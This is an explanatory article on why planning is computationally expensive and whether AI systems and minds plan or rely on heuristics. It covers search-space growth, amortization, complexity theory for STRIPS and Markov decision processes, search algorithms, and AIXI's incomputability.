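# The computational cost of planning, and whether AI systems and minds plan or rely on fast heuristics

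## What planning and fast heuristics are

Planning is choosing an action by generating possible courses of action, predicting their outcomes and comparing them against a goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also call it search. A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and gives an action, or an estimate of how good a situation is, without working through the consequences. A chess player who thinks "if I take the pawn, she takes my knight" is planning, while one who castles early because that usually turns out well is using a heuristic. Planning takes more computation the further ahead it reaches, but a heuristic takes about the same amount however distant the consequences are.

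Planning is one of the oldest topics in AI. In *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, Geffner traces it to the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon developed in the late 1950s. He treats planning as one of three ways to decide what a machine does next. A programmer can write the rule by hand, such as backing up when the machine is too close to a wall. The machine can learn the rule, by trial and error or from examples. Or a planner can derive the action from a description of the available actions and the goal.

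### The parts of a planning problem

A van driver leaves a depot with a parcel for an address across town. The goal is to get there in the least driving time. At each junction the driver picks one of several roads, and the number of options at each step is the branching factor. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a plan covers, which here is the number of junctions. To compare two routes without driving both, the driver needs a model, which is anything that predicts the result of an action, such as a street map with travel times.

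Geffner gives the standard formal version. It has a finite set of states (the van's possible positions), a known initial state, a set of goal states, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the next state for each action, and a positive cost for each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost. This simplest version assumes that every action has a predictable result. In traffic, a turn can have several possible results, and a planner that allows for them needs more computation.

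A policy maps situations to actions. A driver's policy, for example, specifies which way to turn at every junction for every destination. It determines what the agent does, but not how the agent works out what to do. A driver who studies the map at every junction and one who has memorised every turn may follow the same policy, and nobody could distinguish them by the routes they take on an ordinary day.

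### How fast the count grows

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology of planning, notes that K options at each of N decisions give K^N possible sequences. If a trip passes twelve junctions with five roads to choose from at each, there are 5^12 sequences of turns, about 244 million. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs about four minutes to check them all. With twenty junctions there are 5^20 sequences, about 95 trillion, and the same computer needs about three years. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only about four more junctions ahead in the same time.

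Navigation devices avoid most of this work because many sequences of turns lead to the same junction, and the device needs to keep only the best route to each of a city's thousands of junctions. This method helps much less when a situation has many parts. If the van carries twenty parcels, each delivered or still on board, there are over a million possible situations at each junction. Results in complexity theory indicate that no general shortcut is likely to exist for problems of this sort.

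### Paying for computation once

The alternative is to learn a rule and then apply it. Suppose the delivery firm solves ten thousand sample trips by checking every sequence, at four minutes each, and then fits a rule that chooses a turn directly from the van's position and destination. The samples take about four weeks of computing. After that, each answer takes a fraction of a second, and spread over a million trips, the four weeks add less than three seconds a trip. This approach, called amortization, does the long computation once, in training, so that each later decision is quick. If training takes time C, planning takes p per decision and the rule takes r, the rule takes less total time after C/(p − r) decisions, which in this example is about ten thousand trips.

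In current AI the rule is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function made of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable number, its weight. Training means running the network on many examples, measuring the error in its outputs and changing the weights slightly to reduce that error. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and activations are the intermediate values the units take during that run. Training may take months on thousands of processors, while a forward pass takes a small fraction of a second.

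Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, contrasts amortized optimization with direct optimization, which computes a new answer for each situation. With unlimited computing, direct optimization finds the best answer to the problem, while amortized optimization still arrives only at the best guess that its solved examples support. If those examples contain nothing like the right answer, more computing will not supply it. Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a very large amount of computation, while a purely learned player has to see millions of games.

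Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, makes a related distinction between model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent decides by simulating possible outcomes with a model of the world, while a model-free agent relies on stored values or habits, such as a record that turning left at the church has tended to lead to a quick delivery. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the model-based system as slow and computationally demanding but able to find good actions in situations new to the agent, and the model-free system as fast but dependent on past experience. Psychologists make much the same distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour.

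### A closed bridge

If a bridge on the usual route closes, the planner can search again once the bridge is deleted from its map. The rest of the model still holds, and the new route may use streets the van has never driven on. The learned rule turns "at the church, bound for the hospital" into "left", and it keeps giving "left" until somebody retrains it. A model-free agent that keeps learning will eventually adapt, but it has to reach the closed bridge, record the bad result and, over repeated trips, lower the values of the earlier turns that led there. With an out-of-date map, the planner sends the van to the closed bridge too.

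Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to predict the next direction in taxi trips through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a trip's origin, its destination and then each compass direction along the way. One network, trained on shortest routes, gave the true shortest route for 97% of the pairs of places that were absent from its training data. The researchers then added detours by replacing the network's turn, with a fixed probability at each step, with the legal turn it ranked lowest. A planner with the true map would still have completed every trip, but a 1% chance of a detour per step cut the network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and a 10% chance cut it to 6%.

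That collapse depended heavily on the training data. A second network, trained on random walks through the same streets, still produced valid routes 93% of the time when detours replaced half of its turns. The amount of training may matter too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that the original networks made only one pass through their data. In their own experiments on random walks, performance had generally not levelled off after one pass. The original experiment shows how badly a learned rule can fail off its usual path, but its percentages don't apply to learned rules in general.

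Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the more robust network's outputs, got a map with impossible streets, and concluded that the network had no coherent internal map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and disagree. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they altered the activations to indicate a different intersection, the network usually chose a turn that suited the new position. They also found a signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass, that favours turns towards it. They argue that the network fails on detours mainly because it loses track of the taxi's position. Strengthening the correct position signal raised its success on detours from 63% to 72%, which supports this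 explanation but leaves much unexplained. In the network that had learned from shortest routes, the same reading method worked for only about 13% of intersections.

A system can have an accurate map of its world and know the direction of its goal, yet still act on rules of thumb instead of planning. Heading in the direction of the goal is a heuristic, and it can lead a driver into a dead end that checking the whole route would have ruled out. To plan, the network would have to use its map to generate possible routes and compare where they lead.

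### Searching a little, then estimating

Most working systems combine planning with heuristics. The van's computer could limit its search to four junctions ahead, which gives 5^4 or 625 partial routes, and score each by the straight-line distance from its end to the address. It would then take the first turn of the best partial route and repeat the procedure at the next junction. Each decision would take under a thousandth of a second. However, the distance estimate can be misleading. If a river lies in the way, a street that ends at the water's edge scores well, and a search of four junctions may be too short to show that the van can't cross there.

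Such estimates often come from solving an easier version of the problem. Geffner credits this idea to Judea Pearl, whose book *Heuristics* treats straight-line distance as the exact length of the trip for a van that could ignore the roads. A network can also learn the estimate from experience, and it can learn to propose promising actions. An estimate of value shortens the horizon, and a good set of proposals lowers the branching factor. If a learned rule picks the two most promising roads at each junction, the twelve-junction trip has 4,096 sequences instead of 244 million. But the search will miss the best route if that route uses a road the rule discarded.

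AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, used networks for both purposes and combined them with a search that simulated many possible continuations of the game. People may do something similar. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model called plan-until-habit, in which a person thinks a few steps ahead and then relies on habitual values for everything beyond. The results of planning can also train the habit system, so a driver who works out a way around the bridge on Monday doesn't need to work it out again on Friday.

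### Where an AI system can plan

An AI system that contains a neural network can plan in the search code around the network, in text that the network writes, or inside the network.

AlphaGo, for example, uses search code that programmers wrote. The code lays out possible moves and replies, and uses neural networks to propose moves and evaluate positions. We can tell that such a system plans by reading its program.

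A language model is a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can plan in that text. Each forward pass produces one token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model that writes out three possible routes, compares them and then answers has planned across many forward passes, using the text it has written as memory. The text before the answer is called written reasoning, or chain of thought.

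Internal planning would take place in the network's activations, without any search code or written reasoning. In 2022, Millidge doubted that the networks of the time were well suited to it, because a forward pass has a fixed length and search needs repeated steps and branching. He thought larger networks or new designs might change this. Internal planning is the hardest kind to detect. Researchers use probes, which test whether they can read certain information from the activations, and interventions, which change the activations to test whether the network uses that information. Beckmann and colleagues used both on the taxi network. They used a probe to read the taxi's intersection from the activations, and they intervened by editing the activations to move the taxi to a new intersection.

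Researchers disagree about whether trained AI systems plan internally or use a very large stock of heuristics that looks like planning. The disagreement draws on four views of what an agent with limited computation does or should do. Theorists of the ideal planner take perfect planning as the standard of intelligence and treat real agents as approximations to it. Their reference point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that plans over every computable hypothesis about its environment. Theorists of bounded rationality hold that an agent should weigh the benefit of each step of thinking against the computation it takes, and should plan only where the benefit is greater. Some AI researchers expect training to produce networks that plan internally, because one general search procedure can handle more situations than a long list of separate rules. Others expect training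 to produce mostly heuristics, because heuristics take little computation, fit within a short forward pass and are good enough for nearly every situation in training.

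## Why searching through plans is expensive

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon, but a planner doesn't always have to check them all. A navigation device finds the best route across a city without checking 244 million sequences of turns. To show that planning requires a lot of computation, we have to show that no method can avoid it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, comes close to showing this for several kinds of planning.

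### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists measure how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the problem's description. A problem is in the class P if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Finding the quickest route on a street map is in P.

A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, even if finding a solution takes far longer. One example is whether a van can visit fifty addresses and return within eight hours. Adding up the driving times of a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds a suitable route quickly in every case. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation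 takes.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. The hardest problems in a class are "complete" for it, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for the whole class. Nearly all specialists believe that the three classes differ, but Bylander (1994) notes in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that nobody had proved even that P differs from PSPACE, and nobody has still. Most claims that planning is intractable depend on the unproved assumption that these classes differ.

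### Short descriptions of very large problems

Bylander studied STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s that describes a situation as a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, to hand over parcel 7, the van must be at the right address with the parcel on board. Afterwards, the parcel is delivered and no longer on board.

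A problem described by n true-or-false conditions has up to 2^n states. Geffner gives an example with three locations and three tasks, which needs six conditions and so has 64 combinations. Only 24 of these can occur, because the agent can be in only one location at a time. Each further task adds a line or two to the description but doubles the number of states, and with thirty tasks there are over three billion. The running time of a method that examines every state therefore grows exponentially with the length of the description, even if the method spends little time on each state.

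Plans can also be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, n discs take at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a million for twenty discs. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it always has fewer steps than the problem has states.

Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. One half of the proof shows that a moderate amount of memory is enough. To check whether 1,000 steps can lead from one state to another, a program can try every possible halfway state, checking whether 500 steps lead to it and 500 more lead from it to the goal. It checks each half in the same way and reaches single actions after about ten rounds. The program has to store only about ten halfway states at once, but it may run for an extremely long time.

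The other half shows that planning is as hard as anything else in PSPACE. Bylander translated a program running on a computer with limited memory into a planning problem. Each condition records what is in one memory cell or where the computer is in the program, and each action carries out part of one step. A plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. So a planner that was fast on every problem could quickly answer any question that such a computer can answer, however long the computer would take.

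Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. If actions can make conditions true but never false, the problem becomes NP-complete, because no plan then needs more steps than there are conditions. It is in P if each action changes only one condition and never requires a condition to be false. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, meets this last restriction. It is easy to solve, since the robot can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. But that plan may be longer than necessary, and finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

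Nobody knows the exact complexity of planning when each action has only one precondition and one effect. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the shortest plan for such a problem can be exponentially long. For problems with six conditions, and so 64 states, they showed with about two weeks of computation that no shortest plan has more than 39 actions. For seven conditions, they found a problem whose shortest plan has 50 actions, but they couldn't prove that no other problem of that size needs more.

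### Chance and missing information

STRIPS assumes that actions have predictable results. The standard model for actions with uncertain results is the Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each step. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that computing the best policy is P-complete if the agent always sees the current state. A computer can therefore find the best policy in polynomial time, although spreading the work over many processors probably won't speed it up much.

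When the number of steps is limited, a planner can work backward from the last one. It finds the best action in each state with one step remaining, uses those values to find the best action with two steps remaining, and continues back to the start. With 1,000 states, five actions and twenty steps, it evaluates 100,000 combinations of state, action and step, far fewer than the roughly 95 trillion possible sequences of twenty actions.

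This favorable result holds only when every state is listed. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) report that for some very compact descriptions, no method can compute the optimal policy in polynomial time. Unlike Bylander's result, this one holds whether or not P equals PSPACE.

Planning is also harder when the agent sees only part of the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, even with a full list of states. If the agent receives no observations, it needs only a single list of actions, and the problem is NP-complete. Otherwise, it needs an action for every series of observations it might receive. With two possible observations at each of twenty steps, there are about a million series.

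Their paper also implies a limit on what amortization can achieve. An agent with polynomial time and memory for its decisions, such as a trained network, most likely cannot follow an optimal policy in every partly observed problem, even after unlimited training or other computation in advance. It may still do well on most of them.

An agent that can't see the whole state has to track every state it might be in, a set that Geffner calls a belief state. Six true-or-false conditions give 64 states but 2^64 sets of states, about 18 billion billion. The agent also has to consider actions that only gather information, such as a detour to see whether a bridge is open. Rintanen (2004) showed in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* that when the problem is described compactly and the agent sees only part of the state, deciding whether some plan is certain to succeed can take doubly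 exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the description.

An agent can reduce this computation by considering only small policies, meaning those with short descriptions. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy for a partly observed process over a limited number of steps is in a complexity class that is probably easier than PSPACE. The problem is still at least as hard as any in NP, and the best small policy may be worse than the best policy overall.

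Without a limit on a plan's length, the planning problem may have no general solution. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) studied agents that have only probabilistic information about their state and can act for an unlimited time. They proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough plan exists. Even if a search finds no such plan of up to a million steps, a longer one might work. AIXI, the ideal planner, is also incomputable.

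Their proof also covers approximate answers when distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. If rewards instead lose a fixed proportion of their value with each step of delay, those far enough in the future are worth so little that the agent can ignore them and still come close to the best result.

### Skipping parts of the search

Search methods reduce the computation by skipping plans that can't be best or are unlikely to be. Alpha-beta pruning, used in many chess programs, skips only moves that can't affect the choice. Suppose a program has found that a bishop move leaves it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It then considers a rook move and finds a reply that would make it lose a knight. The rook move is already worse than the bishop move, so the program can skip the opponent's other replies.

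A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) leads to 35^8, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. Knuth and Moore (1975) showed in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* that a program using alpha-beta pruning with the best possible move ordering has to evaluate only 2 × 35^4 − 1 of them, about 3 million. To achieve this, it would have to try the strongest move first wherever the order matters, and a program that already knew the strongest moves wouldn't need to search. Real programs order moves with heuristics, such as trying captures first, and achieve part of this reduction. Even perfect ordering only halves the exponent, so the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation, but the number of positions it must evaluate still grows exponentially with depth.

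A* is a method for finding the shortest path to a goal. For each partial route, it adds the length so far to an estimate of the remaining length, and it always extends the route with the lowest total. If a van has driven for ten minutes and the straight line to the address would take six more at top speed, that route's total is sixteen minutes, and A* does not extend it while another route has a total of fourteen. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining length, A* can stop when a complete route has the lowest total, because no other route can be shorter. A* would explore in all directions if the estimate were zero everywhere, and would go straight to the goal if the estimate were perfect.

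The straight-line estimate relaxes the problem by ignoring the roads, and Geffner describes planners that find such relaxations automatically. They take a STRIPS problem and ignore everything that actions make false. In this relaxed problem, a block that moves to a new place also remains in its old one. The length of a relaxed plan is a good estimate of the distance to the goal, even though the plan is useless as instructions. In one of Geffner's examples, block A sits on block B, block C is on the table, and the goal is a stack with B on C and C on A. The relaxed plan has three actions, the same number that the original problem requires. By always moving to the state with the lowest estimate, the planner solves the problem without any search.

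Finding some plan for the relaxed problem is fast, but Bylander's results show that finding the shortest one is NP-complete. Planners therefore use any relaxed plan they find. Its length may exceed the fewest steps needed to solve the original problem, so a planner that uses that length as an estimate can no longer guarantee the best solution.

### Sampling instead of checking everything

Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, concentrates on promising moves and estimates their value by simulation. It builds a tree of positions over many rounds. In each round, it starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't tried. It adds this position to the tree, plays the game to the end with random or quickly chosen moves, and records the result for every move along the path. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, replaces the simulated ending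 with a neural network's estimate.

The method needs a rule for dividing its rounds between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed choosing the move with the highest value of

average result + c√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of rounds that have passed through the position, n is the number that continued with that move, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and that, after 1,000 rounds, one move has won 55% of its 900 and another has won 50% of its 100. Their scores are about 0.64 and 0.76, so the next round goes to the move with the lower average, because its record is less certain.

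This rule eventually settles on the best move, but it may need a very large number of rounds. A move that fails to exactly one reply looks good until the search has tried that reply often. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed problems in which the rule takes far longer to find the best path than checking every path would.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes another sampling method, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of states. It assumes that the agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. From the current state, the algorithm draws C samples for each of K actions, then does the same from each resulting state, down to a depth of H. It then works back to the start, averaging over the samples and picking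 the best action at each point. Having more states doesn't increase the number of samples needed for a reliable average, much as a larger country doesn't need a larger opinion poll.

With K actions, C samples of each and a horizon of H steps, the number of calls to the simulator is about (KC)^H. Five actions and ten samples of each take about 6 million calls for a horizon of four steps and about 39 trillion for eight. Sampling can keep the number of calls from growing with the number of states. But Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that, for any method that relies only on such a simulator, the number of calls must grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

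### Dividing a problem into subgoals

Dividing a plan into stages can shrink the search much more. If the driver on the twelve-junction trip knows that the best route passes a certain bridge after four junctions and a certain roundabout after eight, the trip becomes three separate problems of four steps. Each has 625 possible sequences, so there are 1,875 to search in total instead of 244 million.

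Nearly all of this saving comes from knowing the subgoals. If each stage could end at any of 625 places, the driver would again have 244 million combinations to check. Subgoals can also interfere with each other, so that a planner has to undo one to achieve another. Bylander illustrates this with the Sussman anomaly, a well-known case in which block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that first puts A on B has to take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A is under both other blocks, and the planner has to take B off again to free it.

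In familiar surroundings, good subgoals may be easy to spot. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, calculated how an agent should plan its way through four connected rooms if plans are penalized for detail. The best solution put most of the detail into the doorways on the way to the goal and into nearby steps, and left the rest vague. However, their algorithm found this solution by repeatedly planning over the whole grid, so the result shows where planning is worthwhile but not how an agent could work that out with little computation.

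### When looking further ahead makes plans worse

Even with unlimited computation, a longer horizon wouldn't always be better, because a planner relies on its model's predictions. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and a single error spoils the prediction, a twelve-step forecast is right 54% of the time and a twenty-step forecast 36%. Searching makes this worse because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and among a very large number of plans, some will score well only because of errors in the model. If a map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, few short trips will go near it, but a search across the whole city may well choose a route over it because it looks like a shortcut.

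In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this problem for agents that estimate their model from data. Their planner multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. A γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about ten steps, and 0.99 gives about a hundred. They derived an upper limit on the reward an agent loses by planning with a lower γ than the one used to score its performance.

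The limit has two parts. The first grows as γ falls, because the agent neglects later rewards. The second comes from errors in the model and grows as γ rises, roughly in proportion to 1/((1 − γ)²√n), where n is the number of observations for each state and action. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the second part by about 100, and the agent would need about 10,000 times as much data to offset the increase.

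Jiang and colleagues compare a long horizon to an overly flexible statistical model, which fits the noise in its data. With a long horizon (high γ), more policies can be optimal, depending on the estimated model. An upper limit on the loss can be far above the actual loss, so they also ran experiments on small, randomly generated problems. With little data, the agents did best with a horizon shorter than the true one, and the best horizon grew with more data.

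### From the worst case to ordinary problems

Bylander argues that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, so a theory that requires them can't explain intelligence. He makes an exception for heuristic methods that solve most cases but not all. That exception is broad because complexity results like his concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every problem in a class, but a method could still be fast on almost every problem people meet in practice. The hard cases in Bylander's proof are planning problems constructed to encode computer programs, and few delivery rounds have that structure.

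Experience with large problems supports this distinction. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is a standard example of a problem that is hard in the worst case, yet *Certification of an Optimal TSP Tour Through 85,900 Cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) proved that a tour of that size was the shortest possible. Geffner reports that general planners handle problems with hundreds of actions and variables, especially when the solution doesn't have to be the best one. Bylander himself found that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they arise.

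Planning under uncertainty can also take less computation in practice than the theory suggests. According to Geffner, the most successful entry in the first competition for this kind of planning assumed that every action would have its expected result and made a new plan when something went wrong. This works when the agent can see the state and recover from mistakes, but it can fail badly if a wrong step can't be undone.

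Planning can therefore be hard in the worst case and still be feasible in practice. But the planners that succeed on large problems exploit the problem's structure, using a good estimate of the distance to the goal, a good order for trying moves or a suitable set of subgoals. Geffner notes that general planners without this kind of guidance don't scale up, because there are too many alternatives and only a few lead to the goal.

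Bylander points out that his complexity results apply equally to planners that deliberate, react or reuse stored cases, so the results don't favour heuristics over planning. If a problem is hard for every method, a quick rule saves computation but gets some cases wrong. Some problems do have a quick rule that is always right. In the Tower of Hanoi, the rule is to move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and to make the only legal move with another disc on the turns in between. This rule gives the million moves for twenty discs. An agent that knows it doesn't need to search, although somebody had to discover the rule first.

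## AIXI, an ideal planner that cannot be computed

With unlimited computing power, a program could play chess, Go or backgammon perfectly by working through every possible continuation. Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that predicting the stock market, driving a car or looking after a child would still seem difficult. A programmer can supply the complete rules of chess but not those of a city or a household, so an agent there has to infer the rules from experience while it plans.

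AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that plans with no limit on computation. Marcus Hutter proposed it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In his view, ideal intelligence is exhaustive planning over every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones, and practical agents approximate this ideal. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI a gold standard for general-purpose AI programs and argues that it turns the conceptual problems of AI into purely computational ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, using Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

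### The action rule

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the rule for its choice at time t, which in slightly simplified notation is

next action = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(eₜ₊ₘ) (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × W

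where m sets the horizon, and W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that outputs the percepts e₁ … eₜ₊ₘ when it receives the actions a₁ … aₜ₊ₘ as input.

Each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A program's weight is the probability that fair coin flips would spell it out. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting, now called Solomonoff's prior, in the 1960s for predicting sequences. AIXI learns by dropping from the sum any program that would have produced different percepts from those the agent has received. Shorter programs have more weight among those that remain.

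The rest of the rule alternates between choosing the best action (max) and summing over the percepts that might follow it (Σ). Suppose only two programs still fit a van's experience. A 10-bit program describes a city where a bridge is open, and a 12-bit program describes a city where it is closed. Realistic programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the probability that the bridge is open is 80%. Driving to the bridge earns a reward of 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, an average of 8. The long way round always earns 7. The van can also listen to a traffic report first, which reduces its reward by 1, and then take the better route. This earns 9 or 6, an average of 8.4, so AIXI listens to the report.

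The report is useful because the agent chooses an action after each percept, so it can plan a different response to each thing it might observe. If it had to fix both actions in advance, it would earn at most 7 by listening first. AIXI therefore gathers information whenever it expects doing so to increase its total reward, without a separate rule for exploring.

AIXI also learns quickly if the true environment is computable. Veness and colleagues show that its total expected squared prediction error, over any length of time, is at most about 0.693 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693, even over a billion cycles. This limit covers only predictions about the actions AIXI takes, so AIXI can remain wrong about an action it never tries.

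### Two separate costs

Veness and colleagues divide the rule into two parts, each with its own computational demands: planning, which alternates between choices and sums, and learning, which sums over programs.

The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the horizon, as in any exhaustive search, even if the agent knows exactly how its environment works. But for a known, computable environment and a finite horizon, the calculation would eventually finish.

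The learning part would not finish on any computer. To calculate W, the agent has to know which programs output a given series of percepts. Some programs output the first thousand correctly and then keep running without producing the next one. The agent can't tell whether such a program needs another minute or will run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). His result also rules out a general test for whether a program will ever produce its next output.

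Leike and Hutter give a direct proof that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could simulate AIXI and give no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, but full reward forever once the agent does anything else. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual actions. The environment is also one of AIXI's hypotheses, and no percept ever contradicts it, so its weight never falls below its starting value. The expected reward for doing something else therefore stays above a fixed positive amount, and AIXI would eventually have to do something else. But the agent in this environment is AIXI, so it always does what AIXI would do, which is a contradiction.

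### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. A yes-or-no question is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. Whether a given program ever stops is incomputable, but if it does stop, anyone can confirm this by running it long enough. Whether a program stops on every input is harder to determine, because running the program cannot confirm or refute this. Even a computer with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question, could only refute it, by finding an input on which the program runs forever.

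The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how many alternating quantifiers, "there is" and "for every", they need. "There is a step at which the program stops" needs one quantifier, and "for every input, there is a step at which the program stops" needs two. Each further alternation leads to a level that would require an oracle for the level below.

A problem is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. For the halting problem, the program guesses "no" at first and switches to "yes" if the program it is testing stops. The guess it settles on is always right, but running it never confirms a "no", because the tested program might still stop later. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any time for a provisional answer. Limit-computable problems are the hardest that an ordinary computer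 can approach through such a series of guesses.

Leike and Hutter proved upper limits on how hard several versions of AIXI are to compute:

| Agent | Exactly optimal actions | Nearly optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | one level higher | limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future, standard definition | two levels higher | one level higher |
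| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | one level higher | limit computable |

They also proved that, for some choices of the programming language that sets the weights, the standard version with an infinite future is not limit computable, even if the agent only has to act nearly optimally.

Exact optimality is harder to compute than near optimality because of ties. If the estimated values of two actions are 0.5001 and 0.5000 after a year of computing, the estimates may be converging to different values or to the same one. The agent could take either action if they were equally good, but it can't always find out that they are. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best doesn't need to know, and the margin can shrink over time.

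The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later ends, while the standard one counts rewards only in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another earns 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. The standard agent chooses the second action because the reward of 1 doesn't count. The revised definition corrects this choice and also removes the need to determine which futures last forever.

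Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Nearly optimal AIXI meets this condition if it has a finite lifetime or uses the revised definition, but the condition is weak. A limit-computable agent may take arbitrarily long to settle on a good action, and in general no program can work out in advance how long.

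### Versions that a computer can run

AIXI needs unlimited computation for each new percept. According to *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), this drawback motivated AIXItl, a version with limits on time and program length. In each cycle, AIXItl runs every candidate program for controlling the agent that is shorter than l bits, each for up to t steps. It follows the program with the highest provable value, since a program could otherwise be chosen because it overestimates how well it will do.

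There are about 2^l such programs, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If the programs are up to 100 bits long, about as much information as twelve typed characters, and each runs for a millionth of a second, one decision would take about three million times the age of the universe. The computation time depends on the length of the programs instead of the horizon. The selected program need not plan at all, and if t is small, a good heuristic may beat a planner that runs out of time. AIXItl is related to bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run, but it uses far more computation to find the program than to run it.

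Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior changes the learning part instead. It measures a program by its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, so a program that runs 1,000 times as long has to be about ten bits shorter to get the same weight. This makes predictions computable, because a program that has run for a very long time without output has so little remaining weight that the computer can abandon it with little error. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006) proposes using the speed prior to scale the universal approach down to something computable. The resulting agent predicts less well in environments that take a long time to simulate, and it still has to search through its possible futures. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) analyses the prediction errors of such priors and the time they take to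 compute.

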